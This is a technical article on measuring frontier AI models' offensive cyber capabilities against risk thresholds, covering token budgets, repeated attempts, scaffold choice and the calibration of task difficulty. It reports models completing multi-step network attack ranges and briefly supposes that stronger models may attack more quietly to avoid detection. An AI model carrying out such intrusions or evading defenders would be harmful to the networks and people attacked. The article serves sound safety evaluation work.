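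Performance rose log-linearly with inference compute, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers observed no plateau. Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps with no change to the model. The best single run reached step 22. Models progressed much more slowly on the industrial range, where the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

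Later tests partly qualify the finding that performance does not plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models on 71 capture-the-flag problems, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the corporate range, though, two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the other, Mythos Preview, had completed most of the steps.

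Token budgets also affect time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, first gave GPT-5.3 Codex two million tokens per task and estimated a horizon of 3.1 hours at 50% success. With ten million tokens, the estimate rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus appears to have re-run only the tasks the model had failed. If so, some of the increase may be due to the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

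OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes this model as the first that the company treated as High in cyber, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it met the threshold. An assessor who wanted to use the time horizon as evidence would have to choose between 3.1 and 10.5 hours, and the wording of the threshold doesn't indicate which to use.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens a system needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed the corporate range with less than 30 million tokens. A system that runs out of tokens on such a task might have solved it with more, but the table records an ordinary failure. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of capture-the-flag problems, counts an attempt as failed once it has cost $3. By comparison, runs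 under UK AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

### Putting the budget into the model

An evaluator can include the budget in the IRT model as a covariate, a known quantity that helps to predict the result:

log-odds of success = θ₀ + β log₁₀(T / T₀) − b

Here T is the token budget, T₀ is a reference budget, and θ₀ is the system's ability at T₀. Each tenfold increase in the budget raises that ability by β logits.

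UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Its log-odds of success would rise from −2.94 to −0.85, or by 2.10 logits. The token budget increases 25-fold, or by 1.40 on the log₁₀ scale, so β is about 1.5. At 10 million tokens, the formula predicts a success rate of 13%.

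Suppose the five-task system from the previous section, whose estimated ability was 0.59, had a budget of 2 million tokens per task and the same β. Its ability would be about 2.7 at 50 million tokens, and it would cross the cut score of 1.5 at about 8 million. Anyone who reported only "ability 0.59, below the cut score" would be presenting a result that depends on the chosen budget as a fact about the model.

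A single β for all systems would probably be too simple, because UK AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens. For example, suppose an older model has an ability of 1.0 at 2 million tokens and a β of 0.5, while a newer one has an ability of 0.8 and a β of 1.5. The older model is ahead at 2 million tokens, but the newer one leads by 2.9 to 1.7 at 50 million. Evaluators should estimate β separately for each model, and preferably let it vary with task length.

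Evaluators don't need a separate run for each token budget. If a system solves a task after 7 million tokens of a 50-million-token run, the evaluator can score that run as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million. Because these scores come from the same run, treating them as separate results would make the standard error too small. The formula assumes that the gains continue indefinitely, but some models level off, so a prediction for 500 million tokens from runs that stopped at 50 million would be little better than a guess.

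### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a system has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails all 20 attempts is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 88%. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of attempts behind the scores in several evaluations. The right-hand column below applies the same formula to each number, again assuming a 10% chance per attempt.

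| Evaluation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 3 | 27% |
| UK and US government institutes' test of OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 65% |
| OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini | 12 | 72% |
| Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 96% |

The formula applies to each task separately, so applying it to an average success rate can mislead. A system that succeeds on 10% of attempts overall might have a 10% chance on every task, in which case it would solve 88% of the tasks if given 20 attempts at each. Or it might always solve one task in ten and never solve the others, in which case it would solve no more tasks with 20 attempts than with one.

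The estimate of p may also be very uncertain. Kimi K3 completed the corporate range in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45% per attempt. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 5% to nearly 100%.

When using a Rasch model, it is better to estimate ability from single attempts and calculate the effect of repeats afterwards than to enter "solved at least once in 20 attempts" as one result. On a task with a 10% chance of success per attempt, allowing 20 attempts raises the log-odds of success by 4.2, but on a task with a 1% chance it raises them by only 3.1. Repeats therefore change the shape of the curve relating ability to success as well as shifting it, so the Rasch formula no longer fits.

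An attempt also needs a definition, because in UK AISI's capture-the-flag tests a model can submit an answer, learn that it is wrong and continue in the same run. The number of attempts also affects how long each can be. Twenty attempts of 50 million tokens each use a billion tokens, which could instead go to one much longer run. McFadyen and colleagues compared these two ways of using the same total number of tokens on Terminal-Bench. Ten short attempts solved 72% of tasks and one long attempt solved 66%, but Opus 4.6 did better with the long attempt. They did not test this on cyber tasks.

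### When an attacker can try again

Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that keep a record of earlier attempts. Someone looking for flaws in a program can often work on a private copy, where failed attempts use only computing power and nobody else sees them. On a company's live network, failed attempts may lock accounts or alert the staff. Wei and colleagues allow the attacker only one attempt on targets like this.

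One attempt is a reasonable assumption if failure always exposes the attacker, but often it will not. Suppose the chance of success is 10% per attempt and the attacker plans up to 20 attempts, but each failure carries some risk that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out:

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 18% |
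| 100% | 10% |

Even a modest chance of detection removes much of the benefit of trying repeatedly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). UK AISI's ranges had no defenders, so ten attempts there don't measure the risk of being detected. Stronger models may learn to work more quietly.

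Attackers can avoid the limit by changing targets. A criminal willing to breach any one of 20 similar companies has 20 attempts, even if every company detects the first failure. The chance of breaching at least one is again 88% if the outcomes are independent. In practice they are not fully independent, because companies use much of the same software and may warn one another.

The right number of attempts depends on the threshold. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold covers developing exploits for unknown flaws. An attacker can often do this on private copies of the software, so many attempts are realistic. Another part covers carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets, for which an assessor should count one attempt per target, or a few with an explicit chance of detection.

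### Choosing the budget and the scaffold

A fixed token budget is best for tracking progress over time, because higher scores then can't come from a larger budget. UK AISI uses 2.5 million tokens per task for its trend estimates and accepts that this understates what the models can do. That understatement is a serious defect when the decision is about risk, so the budget should then be the largest that a plausible attacker would spend. A run of 50 million tokens costs $10, so such a budget is well beyond what many evaluations allow.

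Irregular has proposed looking for a sensible token limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is too small for the system to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a criminal with many possible targets would spend. It is less suitable for a state that wants to get into one particular network, since the state would keep spending well past that point.

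The choice of scaffold involves a similar trade-off. A single reference scaffold keeps comparisons fair, and Bulut's results suggest it ranks models well. For 25 models on Terminal-Bench, the model effects estimated from other scaffolds correlated at 0.95 with ability in the reference scaffold. A simple scaffold can also perform well. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that those two commercial products did no better than METR's own default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

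But a threshold decision needs more than a correct ranking, because attackers can improve their tools. In 2025 Wei and colleagues raised a small open model's performance on beginner-level capture-the-flag problems by more than 40% with eight hours of computing on one high-end chip. To assess risk, evaluators should therefore search for the best scaffold they can find. However, the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five scaffolds were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 0.3 logits, the highest would overstate ability by about 0.35 logits on average. Retesting the winning scaffold on fresh tasks removes this bias. A developer that hopes to stay below a threshold also has little reason to search hard, so the policy should specify how much effort the search requires or let outside evaluators do it.

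A developer can reasonably run both kinds of test, using a fixed budget and scaffold to measure progress, and a large budget and the best scaffold to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. It should put the two sets of results on one scale only if the item response model includes terms for budget and scaffold.

### A threshold with its conditions

UK AISI already words its time horizons with the token budget, the success rate and the kind of task attached. A capability threshold could follow a similar pattern:

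> A model reaches the threshold if its ability is at least [cut score] on [scale and version]. Ability is estimated from single attempts by [exact version], with safeguards [on or off], running in [scaffold and version] with [tools], and given [number] tokens per attempt and [feedback on success or none]. The cut score assumes an attacker who can make [number] attempts at [type of target].

In an example with invented numbers, the system might be tested with safeguards off, the best scaffold from a search of stated length, a command line and standard analysis tools, 50 million tokens per attempt, and a signal when it succeeds. The cut score might be 1.5, assuming 20 attempts at software that an attacker can copy and one attempt at each defended network.

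Changing any of these conditions changes the threshold, even if the cut score stays the same. With a β of 1.5, raising the budget from 50 million to 100 million tokens would add 0.45 logits to a system's ability. Systems that scored 1.05 under the old conditions would then reach a cut score of 1.5. To keep the threshold where it was, a developer would have to raise the cut score to 1.95.

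## Measuring how hard each cyber task is

An ability estimate depends on the difficulties of the tasks behind it, and the five-task example simply took those as known. Calibration is the work of estimating each task's difficulty, and sometimes its discrimination, before using the task to score new systems. Evaluators have four sources to draw on:

| Source of the difficulty | What it requires | A task no model has solved | Typical error |
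|---|---|---|---|
| Results of many models | Dozens of varied models that have attempted the task | Has no finite difficulty | Unstable values when models are few or alike |
| Human completion times | Experts who do the task or estimate its length | Gets a finite value | A long task for people may be easy for an AI, or the reverse |
| Expert rubric | A rater who knows the solution | Gets a finite value | Raters disagree, and they judge difficulty for people |
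| Annotation by a language model | A written rubric and a capable annotator | Gets a finite value | The annotator may overlook what makes the task hard |

### Difficulty from the results of many models

An analyst can estimate a task's difficulty from the table of results. The estimate is higher when fewer models solve the task and when the models that fail it are more capable. This is the only one of the four methods that directly measures difficulty for AI systems. In the Rasch model, each system adds P(1 − P) of information about a task's difficulty, just as each task does about a system's ability.

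Suppose the abilities of 30 models are known, with ten models at −1, ten at 0 and ten at 1. For a task of difficulty 0, the information adds up to 6.4, so the standard error of the difficulty is 0.39 logits. For a task of difficulty 3, the standard error rises to 0.77 logits, because on average fewer than two of the 30 models solve it. The tasks that matter most for a threshold tend to be ones that few models solve, since a cut score usually lies above the ability of most existing models.

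The standard error also depends on how the models' abilities are spread. If 15 models had an ability of −3 and 15 an ability of 3, the standard error for the task of difficulty 0 would be 0.86, over twice as large. The weak models would nearly always fail the task and the strong ones would nearly always solve it, so the results would give little information about where between −3 and 3 its difficulty lies.

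When every model fails a task, a higher difficulty always makes that result more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. With the 30 evenly spread models, for example, the chance that all of them fail is 14% if the difficulty is 3, 76% if it is 5 and 99% if it is 8. When every model solves a task, the estimate is minus infinity. The results show that such a task is hard or easy but put no limit on how hard or easy it is.

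The estimate of a task's discrimination can also grow without limit. If every model above some ability solves the task and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better. With the two clusters of models at abilities −3 and 3, a task of difficulty 0 has a 23% chance of producing this pattern even if its true discrimination is 1.

This problem occurs in real cyber tests. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a time when some recent models had solved most of its single-skill tasks, including those rated hard. No model had yet solved any of its new multi-step scenarios, so their difficulty could not have been estimated from model results alone.

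Analysts often delete tasks on which all models get the same result. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did so in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, when they fitted IRT models to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Deleting these tasks does no harm when comparing models already tested, but it could be a serious loss when setting a threshold, because the tasks that no model has solved yet are the ones that would distinguish the next model from current ones.

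### How many models are enough

*Latency-Response Theory Model*, a 2025 paper, is one of the few studies to vary the number of models directly. It fitted subsets of a pool of 140 language models and compared the resulting task parameters with reference values. With 50 models, ordinary IRT gave unusable difficulties and discriminations because some estimates diverged towards infinity. The paper's own method, which also uses the length of each model's written reasoning, still gave valid estimates. Cyber evaluators might use token counts in the same way, although token counts also depend on the scaffold.

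Adding tasks does not make up for a shortage of models. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that more tasks improved estimates of models' abilities but generally did little to improve estimates of tasks' difficulty and discrimination. If a developer has 30 models, having them attempt a thousand other tasks helps it assess a particular task only by measuring the models' abilities more precisely.

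Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the estimation methods themselves. They took task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three IRT models, and compared four methods over 18,000 conditions:

- marginal maximum likelihood, which estimates the task parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities
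- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values and so shows how uncertain each one is
- variational inference, a faster approximation to the same kind of answer
- a neural estimator, which trains a network to produce the parameters

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale could give unreliable rankings and task parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed, for instance because they fell into clusters.

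This matters less when choosing software for cyber testing, because thirty models and 100 tasks produce only 3,000 results. A developer can run Markov chain Monte Carlo on that many results and has little reason to use a fast approximation. But the slower method can't make up for missing information. If there are few models, or their abilities are clustered, it will give very wide intervals for the difficulty of many tasks.

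### What priors repair

A prior keeps estimates finite by making extreme values less plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on each task's discrimination, which keeps it positive and shrinks very large estimates. They put a normal prior on each task's intercept, which is the log-odds that a system of ability zero succeeds.

They then checked whether the estimates were stable. They divided the models at random into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half separately, and picked the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in one half. If those tasks really separate strong from weak models, their discrimination should be about as high in the other half. These are the averages over ten random divisions:

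| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Both benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but the statistical problem would be the same for cyber tasks. The highest of many noisy estimates are mostly too high by chance. An evaluator who built a short test from the tasks with the highest estimated discrimination would also overestimate the test's precision, because information grows with the square of discrimination. If the true discrimination is 28% of the estimate, the test gives 8% of the expected information about a model with an even chance of success on each task, and the standard error is about 3.6 times as large as expected. If the true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, the standard error is about 1.5 times as large.

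The priors help a great deal, but a third of the apparent discrimination on AdvBench still disappeared, even though the study had far more models than most cyber evaluators do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination failed on all eight benchmarks. A developer with 30 models therefore probably has tasks that differ in discrimination, but can't measure the differences well. A sensible compromise is to let discrimination vary under a strong prior centred on 1, and to keep the Rasch model if letting it vary does not improve predictions.

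### Human time in place of difficulty

METR's 2025 method for measuring time horizons avoids the need for many models. It replaces a task's unknown difficulty with the logarithm of the time a human expert needs, as Peters (2025) explains in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. Using logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the system's 50% time horizon. The analyst already knows t, so a single model's results are enough to estimate h and a by logistic regression. The analyst can also place a 25-hour task on the scale before any model solves it.

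A system with a horizon of three hours and a slope a of 0.6 solves 35% of six-hour tasks and 14% of 24-hour tasks. It solves 80% of 36-minute tasks, which are about 2.3 halvings shorter than its horizon.

In this method each system has its own slope, whereas in the two-parameter IRT model each task does. The ranking of two systems can therefore depend on the success rate. A system with a slope of 1.2 and a horizon of two hours at 50% is behind at that rate, but it is ahead at 80%, where its horizon is 54 minutes. A threshold in hours therefore has to include a success rate.

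Peters, a software engineer working at his own expense, applied the method to five sets of tasks:

| Dataset | Tasks | Range of human times | Where the times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Peters timed some and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds–4 minutes | Estimates with AI assistance |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds–10 minutes | Estimates with AI assistance |
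| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes–6 hours | Estimates with AI assistance |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes–25 hours | First-solve times in competitions |

Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that horizons had doubled about every five months. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He attributed this mainly to chance, because each model attempted each task only once and few tasks were longer than ten minutes.

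Cybench's times also have problems, although they look like the most reliable in the table. Each is a first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team in a competition took to submit the answer. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* objects that teams choose when to start a problem, that some of the time is spent running slow computations, and that different competitions attract teams of different skill. Peters agreed that using times from elite teams as his main reference could be a significant reason his horizons were about a tenth as long as those METR had found for software tasks.

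The effect of this error depends on whether it is the same for every task. If ordinary professionals took three times as long as the fastest team on every task, all the difficulties would shift by the same amount, so their order and spacing would stay the same and only statements in hours would be wrong. If the ratio grew with difficulty, because only exceptional teams solve the hardest problems quickly, the scale would show the hardest tasks as closer together than they are, and a threshold is likely to fall in that range.

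In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters proposed paying a security expert for time estimates, running each model three to five times per task, and adding CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real vulnerabilities. The 2026 study by Lyptus Research made several of these improvements. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the study used Peters's five benchmarks and the two new ones, and produced a dataset of 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex had one of 3.1 hours at the same token budget. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

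A horizon of 3.1 hours is 31 times Peters's six minutes, though the models were less than a year apart. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon would grow only 3.4 times in ten months. The two newest models were above Lyptus's trend, but most of the remaining factor of nine probably comes from differences in tasks, times and set-up. Peters, for example, stopped his systems after at most 25 tool calls. Horizons from two studies are not interchangeable even though both are in hours, just as abilities from two IRT scales are not.

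### When time misleads about an AI

The time a task takes people is only a stand-in for its difficulty. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks it used to calculate time horizons, and used expert estimates for the others. It notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard.

Several things could explain this. A person may need a day to read a large body of code that a model can read in minutes, so the time reflects the amount of work more than the skill required. A model may have seen a published solution, which makes a ten-hour problem easy for it but doesn't change the human time. Conversely, Peters suggests that models may do badly where a single wrong step causes failure with little feedback, and an expert who knows what to avoid could finish such a task quickly.

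These differences also flatten the fitted curve. Suppose each doubling of human time adds 0.75 logits of difficulty on average, but tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for AI with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. A regression on time alone mixes easy and hard tasks of each length, which lowers the slope from 0.75 to about 0.55. For a system with a 50% horizon of three hours, this reduces the 80% horizon from 50 minutes to 31. The flatter curve describes fairly well how often the system succeeds on a random task of a given length, but an evaluator might take it to mean that the system is unreliable, when it may be very consistent about which tasks it can do.

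If most models fail one task that takes humans four hours but solve another that takes just as long, the tasks differ in some way that human completion time doesn't measure. An analyst with results from several models can spot such cases, and should then give those results more weight than human time when estimating difficulty.

### Expert rubrics

Irregular designed its SOLVE rubric to rate challenges without recruiting people to attempt them. A rater who knows the solution answers questions about four components: how hard the code is to analyse, how hard the vulnerability is to find, how hard it is to exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. Each component gets a score from 0 to 10, and a formula combines these into an overall score close to the highest of the four. Irregular describes challenges scoring below 4 as suitable for a newcomer and those scoring 9 or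 above as requiring top researchers.

The company checked the scores against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, a competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one problem. The measure was R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for:

| SOLVE score compared with | R² |
|---|---|
| Difficulty label chosen by the challenge's authors | 0.79 |
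| Number of teams that solved it (logarithm) | 0.83 |
| First-solve time (logarithm) | 0.72 |

These are good results, considering that the number of solving teams and the first-solve time have an R² of only 0.88 with each other. But with just 16 challenges, an R² of 0.83 is consistent, by the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.94. Irregular also chose the challenges, and its scores for several of them were clearly too high or too low.

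The check concerns human teams, and Irregular says it is unclear, even in theory, whether difficulty is similar for people and for AI. Irregular's private tests give some indirect evidence that it is, since models improved on easy and medium tasks before they began to solve hard ones. The difficulty tiers therefore seem to have put tasks in roughly the right order for AI. But calibration requires predicting whether a given model will solve a given new task, and a roughly correct order is far from enough for that.

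The SOLVE rubric also cannot score a task that consists of discovering a zero-day, because a rater has to know the vulnerability to judge how hard it is to find. This gap affects cyber thresholds in particular, since OpenAI's Critical threshold is largely about the ability to discover zero-days. A rater could at best score the flaw after somebody has found it, when it may look more obvious than it was.

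A later version covers attacks with several steps. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes ratings for six capabilities, including reconnaissance and avoiding detection, with a table of written descriptions for each level and a review by colleagues. The score of a step is:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

The c's are the scores for the n capabilities that the formula combines, and there are five of these. The highest score largely determines the result, so a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2 overall. The same formula combines the scores for the steps. Planning is scored separately, once for the whole scenario, and adds at most two points. Irregular rated a ten-step scenario based on a Russian espionage group's methods at 5.4, although its hardest step scored 3.4.

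It is unclear whether 5.4 is the right total. Irregular bases the two-point limit for planning on its own data and calls it a current best estimate, and it does not compare the SOLVE+ scores with results from people or models. A point on either rubric is also not a logit, so an analyst who wants to use the scores in an IRT model has to estimate the conversion from tasks that have both a rubric score and results from several systems.

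### Demands annotated by a language model

A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of tasks at little cost. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for general abilities. They defined a set of abilities, wrote a rubric for each, and had a language model rate how much of each ability a task demands. A system's level of an ability then follows from how its success rate falls as tasks demand more of that ability.

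Since the rating depends only on the task, it doesn't change when the pool of tested systems changes, and a new task can be rated before anyone attempts it. Each task also gets a separate rating for how much it demands of each ability, instead of a single difficulty score. For a cyber task, one rating might cover the amount of code to analyse and another the number of steps to plan.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues' approach predicts well. Their own experiments concern propensities, such as a tendency to avoid risk, where too much or too little can cause failure. They used GPT-4.1 to annotate the range of each propensity that a task allows. Propensity estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and combining propensities with capabilities improved the predictions.

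This is better evidence of prediction on new tasks than SOLVE has, but it comes from simple multiple-choice questions that the researchers deliberately made easy. A cyber task may be hard because of one detail that its description doesn't reveal, and an annotator without the solution could easily miss it. An annotator that can solve the task may underrate its difficulty. To check for these errors, a developer would have the language model annotate tasks whose difficulties the developer already knows from results, and compare the annotations with those difficulties before trusting the model's annotations for other tasks.

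### A procedure for 30 models and 100 tasks

A developer with about 30 models has too few to rely on their results alone, but enough to correct human times where they mislead. It can combine the two by using each task's human time as a prior for its difficulty:

b = α + β log₂ t + e

Here t is the time in hours, α is the average difficulty of a one-hour task, and β is the difficulty that each doubling of time adds. The remainder e is the part of a task's difficulty that time does not predict, and is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The developer estimates α, β and s, along with the difficulties and abilities, from the table of results. If time predicts difficulty badly, s will be large and the prior will have little influence.

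In this example with invented numbers, α is 0, β is 0.75 and s is 1. The 30 models are again at −1, 0 and 1, ten at each level, and every task has a discrimination of 1. The last column gives the most probable difficulty after combining both kinds of evidence, with its approximate standard error.

| Human time | Difficulty from time alone | Models that solve it | Difficulty from results alone | Combined difficulty |
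|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0 | 12 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |
| 4 hours | 1.5 | 2 of 30 | 2.9 | 2.5 ± 0.5 |
| 16 hours | 3.0 | 0 of 30 | infinite | 3.8 ± 0.7 |

The results almost completely determine the difficulty estimate for the one-hour task. They also show that the four-hour task is considerably harder for AI than expected from its length. For the 16-hour task, the prior keeps the estimate finite, and the 30 failures raise it from 3.0. The formula could also include terms for rubric scores or annotated demands, but with 100 tasks it would be wise to add only one or two.

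Before fitting, the developer should have experts time as many tasks as it can, and mark the remaining times as estimates. Several attempts per model and task reduce the effect of luck, but five attempts by one model do not count as five models. Similarly, ten near-identical versions from one family may share the same gaps, in which case a set of 30 models contains much less information than the formula assumes.

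The next step is to check whether the calibration works for models that weren't used to fit it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested shortened benchmarks by holding out a random quarter of their models, and repeated this 20 times. For a threshold, holding out the newest models is better, because the developer will apply the scale to even newer ones. The developer could fit the difficulties on the 24 oldest models, estimate the ability of each of the six newest from 50 of the tasks, and predict their results on the other 50. About 70% of the attempts predicted to have a 70% chance of success should succeed. If the new models solve many more of the long tasks than predicted, the line relating time to difficulty is probably too steep at the top.

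The developer should test the prior separately by removing all results for 20 tasks and predicting those results from human time alone. This shows how well the prior could place a new task on the scale before any model has attempted it.

It can then simulate to see how accurately 30 models and 100 tasks determine the parameters. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is called parameter recovery:

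1. Treat the fitted abilities and difficulties as the truth.
2. Calculate each system's chance of success on each task, and draw a new table of successes and failures at random.
3. Fit the model to the new table exactly as before.
4. Put the two sets of values on a common scale and compare them.

The developer would repeat this perhaps a few hundred times. The study gives both sets of values the same mean and standard deviation, then compares them by correlation and average error. That is reasonable for studying how well language models grade short answers, but for a threshold it could hide the most important error. If every refit placed the hard tasks half a logit too low, the adjustment could remove much of the evidence. The developer should instead fix the scale with its reference systems or tasks, as it would in real use, and separately examine the errors for tasks near the cut score.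 It should also count how often the 95% intervals contain the true difficulty.

If the errors near the cut score are too large, the developer needs results from more high-ability models or better human times for the long tasks. Adding easy tasks will not help. The simulation assumes the human times are correct, so it can't reveal errors in them. Suppose a system's score depends on 25 tasks like the 16-hour one. Independent errors of 0.7 logits in the tasks' difficulties would largely cancel, leaving an error of about 0.15 logits in the system's estimated ability. But if the experts had estimated eight hours for every task that takes 16, all 25 difficulties would be about 0.4 logits too low. The ability estimate would be too low by the same amount, and adding more tasks timed the same way would not correct it.

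## Checking whether one ability scale fits AI systems

Even with accurate task difficulties, an ability estimate can mislead if the item response model does not fit the systems. The models described so far assume that a single number captures a system's ability, that its results on different tasks are independent once that ability is accounted for, that a task is equally hard for all systems of the same ability, and that every system performs as well as it can. AI systems can violate each of these assumptions. Some violations could make a dangerous system look safe, while others mainly make the stated margin of error too small.

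### One cyber ability or several

If one ability governs all cyber tasks, a system that improves at one kind should improve at the others too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains a possible counterexample. From GPT‑5.6 Sol to Astra, average success on ten long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, a gain of about 1.36 logits. Average success on short evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%, whereas the same gain in logits would have raised it to about 80%. This evidence is limited, because there are only 22 short tasks and evasion is one of three kinds. If some evasion tasks were easy for both models and the rest far too hard for both, average success could stay near 50% while ability rose considerably.

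Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, tested six systems on breaking into web applications and on spreading through simulated company networks. These are average success rates over three runs:

| System | Web applications | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
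| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The models rank in the same order on web application and network tasks, apart from a tie, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 0.12 logits on web applications and 0.96 on networks. Higher discrimination for the network tasks can't explain this, because it would widen every gap, whereas the gap between Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 shrinks from 1.70 logits on web applications to 1.08 on networks. Chance might explain it, since results varied a great deal between runs.

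The closest work to an IRT study of this question is *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a Rasch model to eleven systems' results on 250 defensive tasks. Each task required a system to find and repair flaws in real software. The study did not test whether one ability was enough to explain the results. The four best systems scored within three points of one another, and the leader changed with the class of weakness. Opus 5.5 and Astra each led three of the ten classes, Gemini 4 Argon led two and Muse Wonder one, with one tie. Four equally able systems would split the lead in roughly this way by chance, so the split is weak evidence of specialisation.

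### Counting abilities with factor analysis

Factor analysis is the standard way to find out how many abilities a set of tests measures. It starts from the correlations between test scores across many systems. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, it separates the variation that tests share, which analysts attribute to common underlying factors, from the variation specific to each test.

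Suppose two exploit tests correlate with each other at 0.8, as do two network tests, but each exploit test correlates with each network test at only 0.3. In principal components analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis, the first component accounts for 60% of the variation in the four scores. A second component, the difference between exploit and network scores, accounts for another 30%. If all the correlations were 0.8, the first component would account for 85% and the other three for 5% each.

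Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied factor analysis to 134 models' abilities on their eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. They interpreted the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm. Some of the usual criteria favoured three factors and others two, so one factor is not enough. An average over such tests can be nearly meaningless. For example, models that do well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

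Scores on capability tests correlate more strongly with one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten capability benchmarks and 156 models. Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study that identified three factors among 29 models and another that settled on two, with a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis whose second component matches a profile common in Claude models, strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

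The share of variation that a general factor explains depends on how much the models in the pool differ in general ability, so a large general factor across all models is weaker evidence that one scale fits the models near a threshold. Suppose general ability varies across all models with a standard deviation of 2 logits, and skill specific to networks varies with a standard deviation of 0.7. General ability then accounts for 89% of the variation in network performance. The models near a threshold are the few leading ones, and if their general ability varies with a standard deviation of only 0.5, it accounts for 34% of the variation among them.

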